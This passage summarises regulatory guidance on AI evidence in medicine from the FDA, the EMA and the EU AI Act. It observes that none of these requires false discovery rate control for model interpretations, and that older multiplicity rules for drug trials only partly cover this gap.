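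Regulators focus more on the decision at stake. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI evidence for medicines ties the evidence a company needs to how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A separate draft for medical devices covers testing on independent data and performance across patient groups. The European Medicines Agency took a similar risk-based approach in a 2024 paper, and the two agencies published shared principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be appropriately accurate.

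None of these documents appears to require FDR control, or any other specific form of error control, for model interpretations. Older rules for drug trials partly fill this gap. When a company seeks approval based on several outcomes or subgroups, regulators generally expect it to limit the chance of making even one false claim. This protects patients if a new trial tests a subgroup that a model found, but it does not apply to the ranking that suggested the subgroup.
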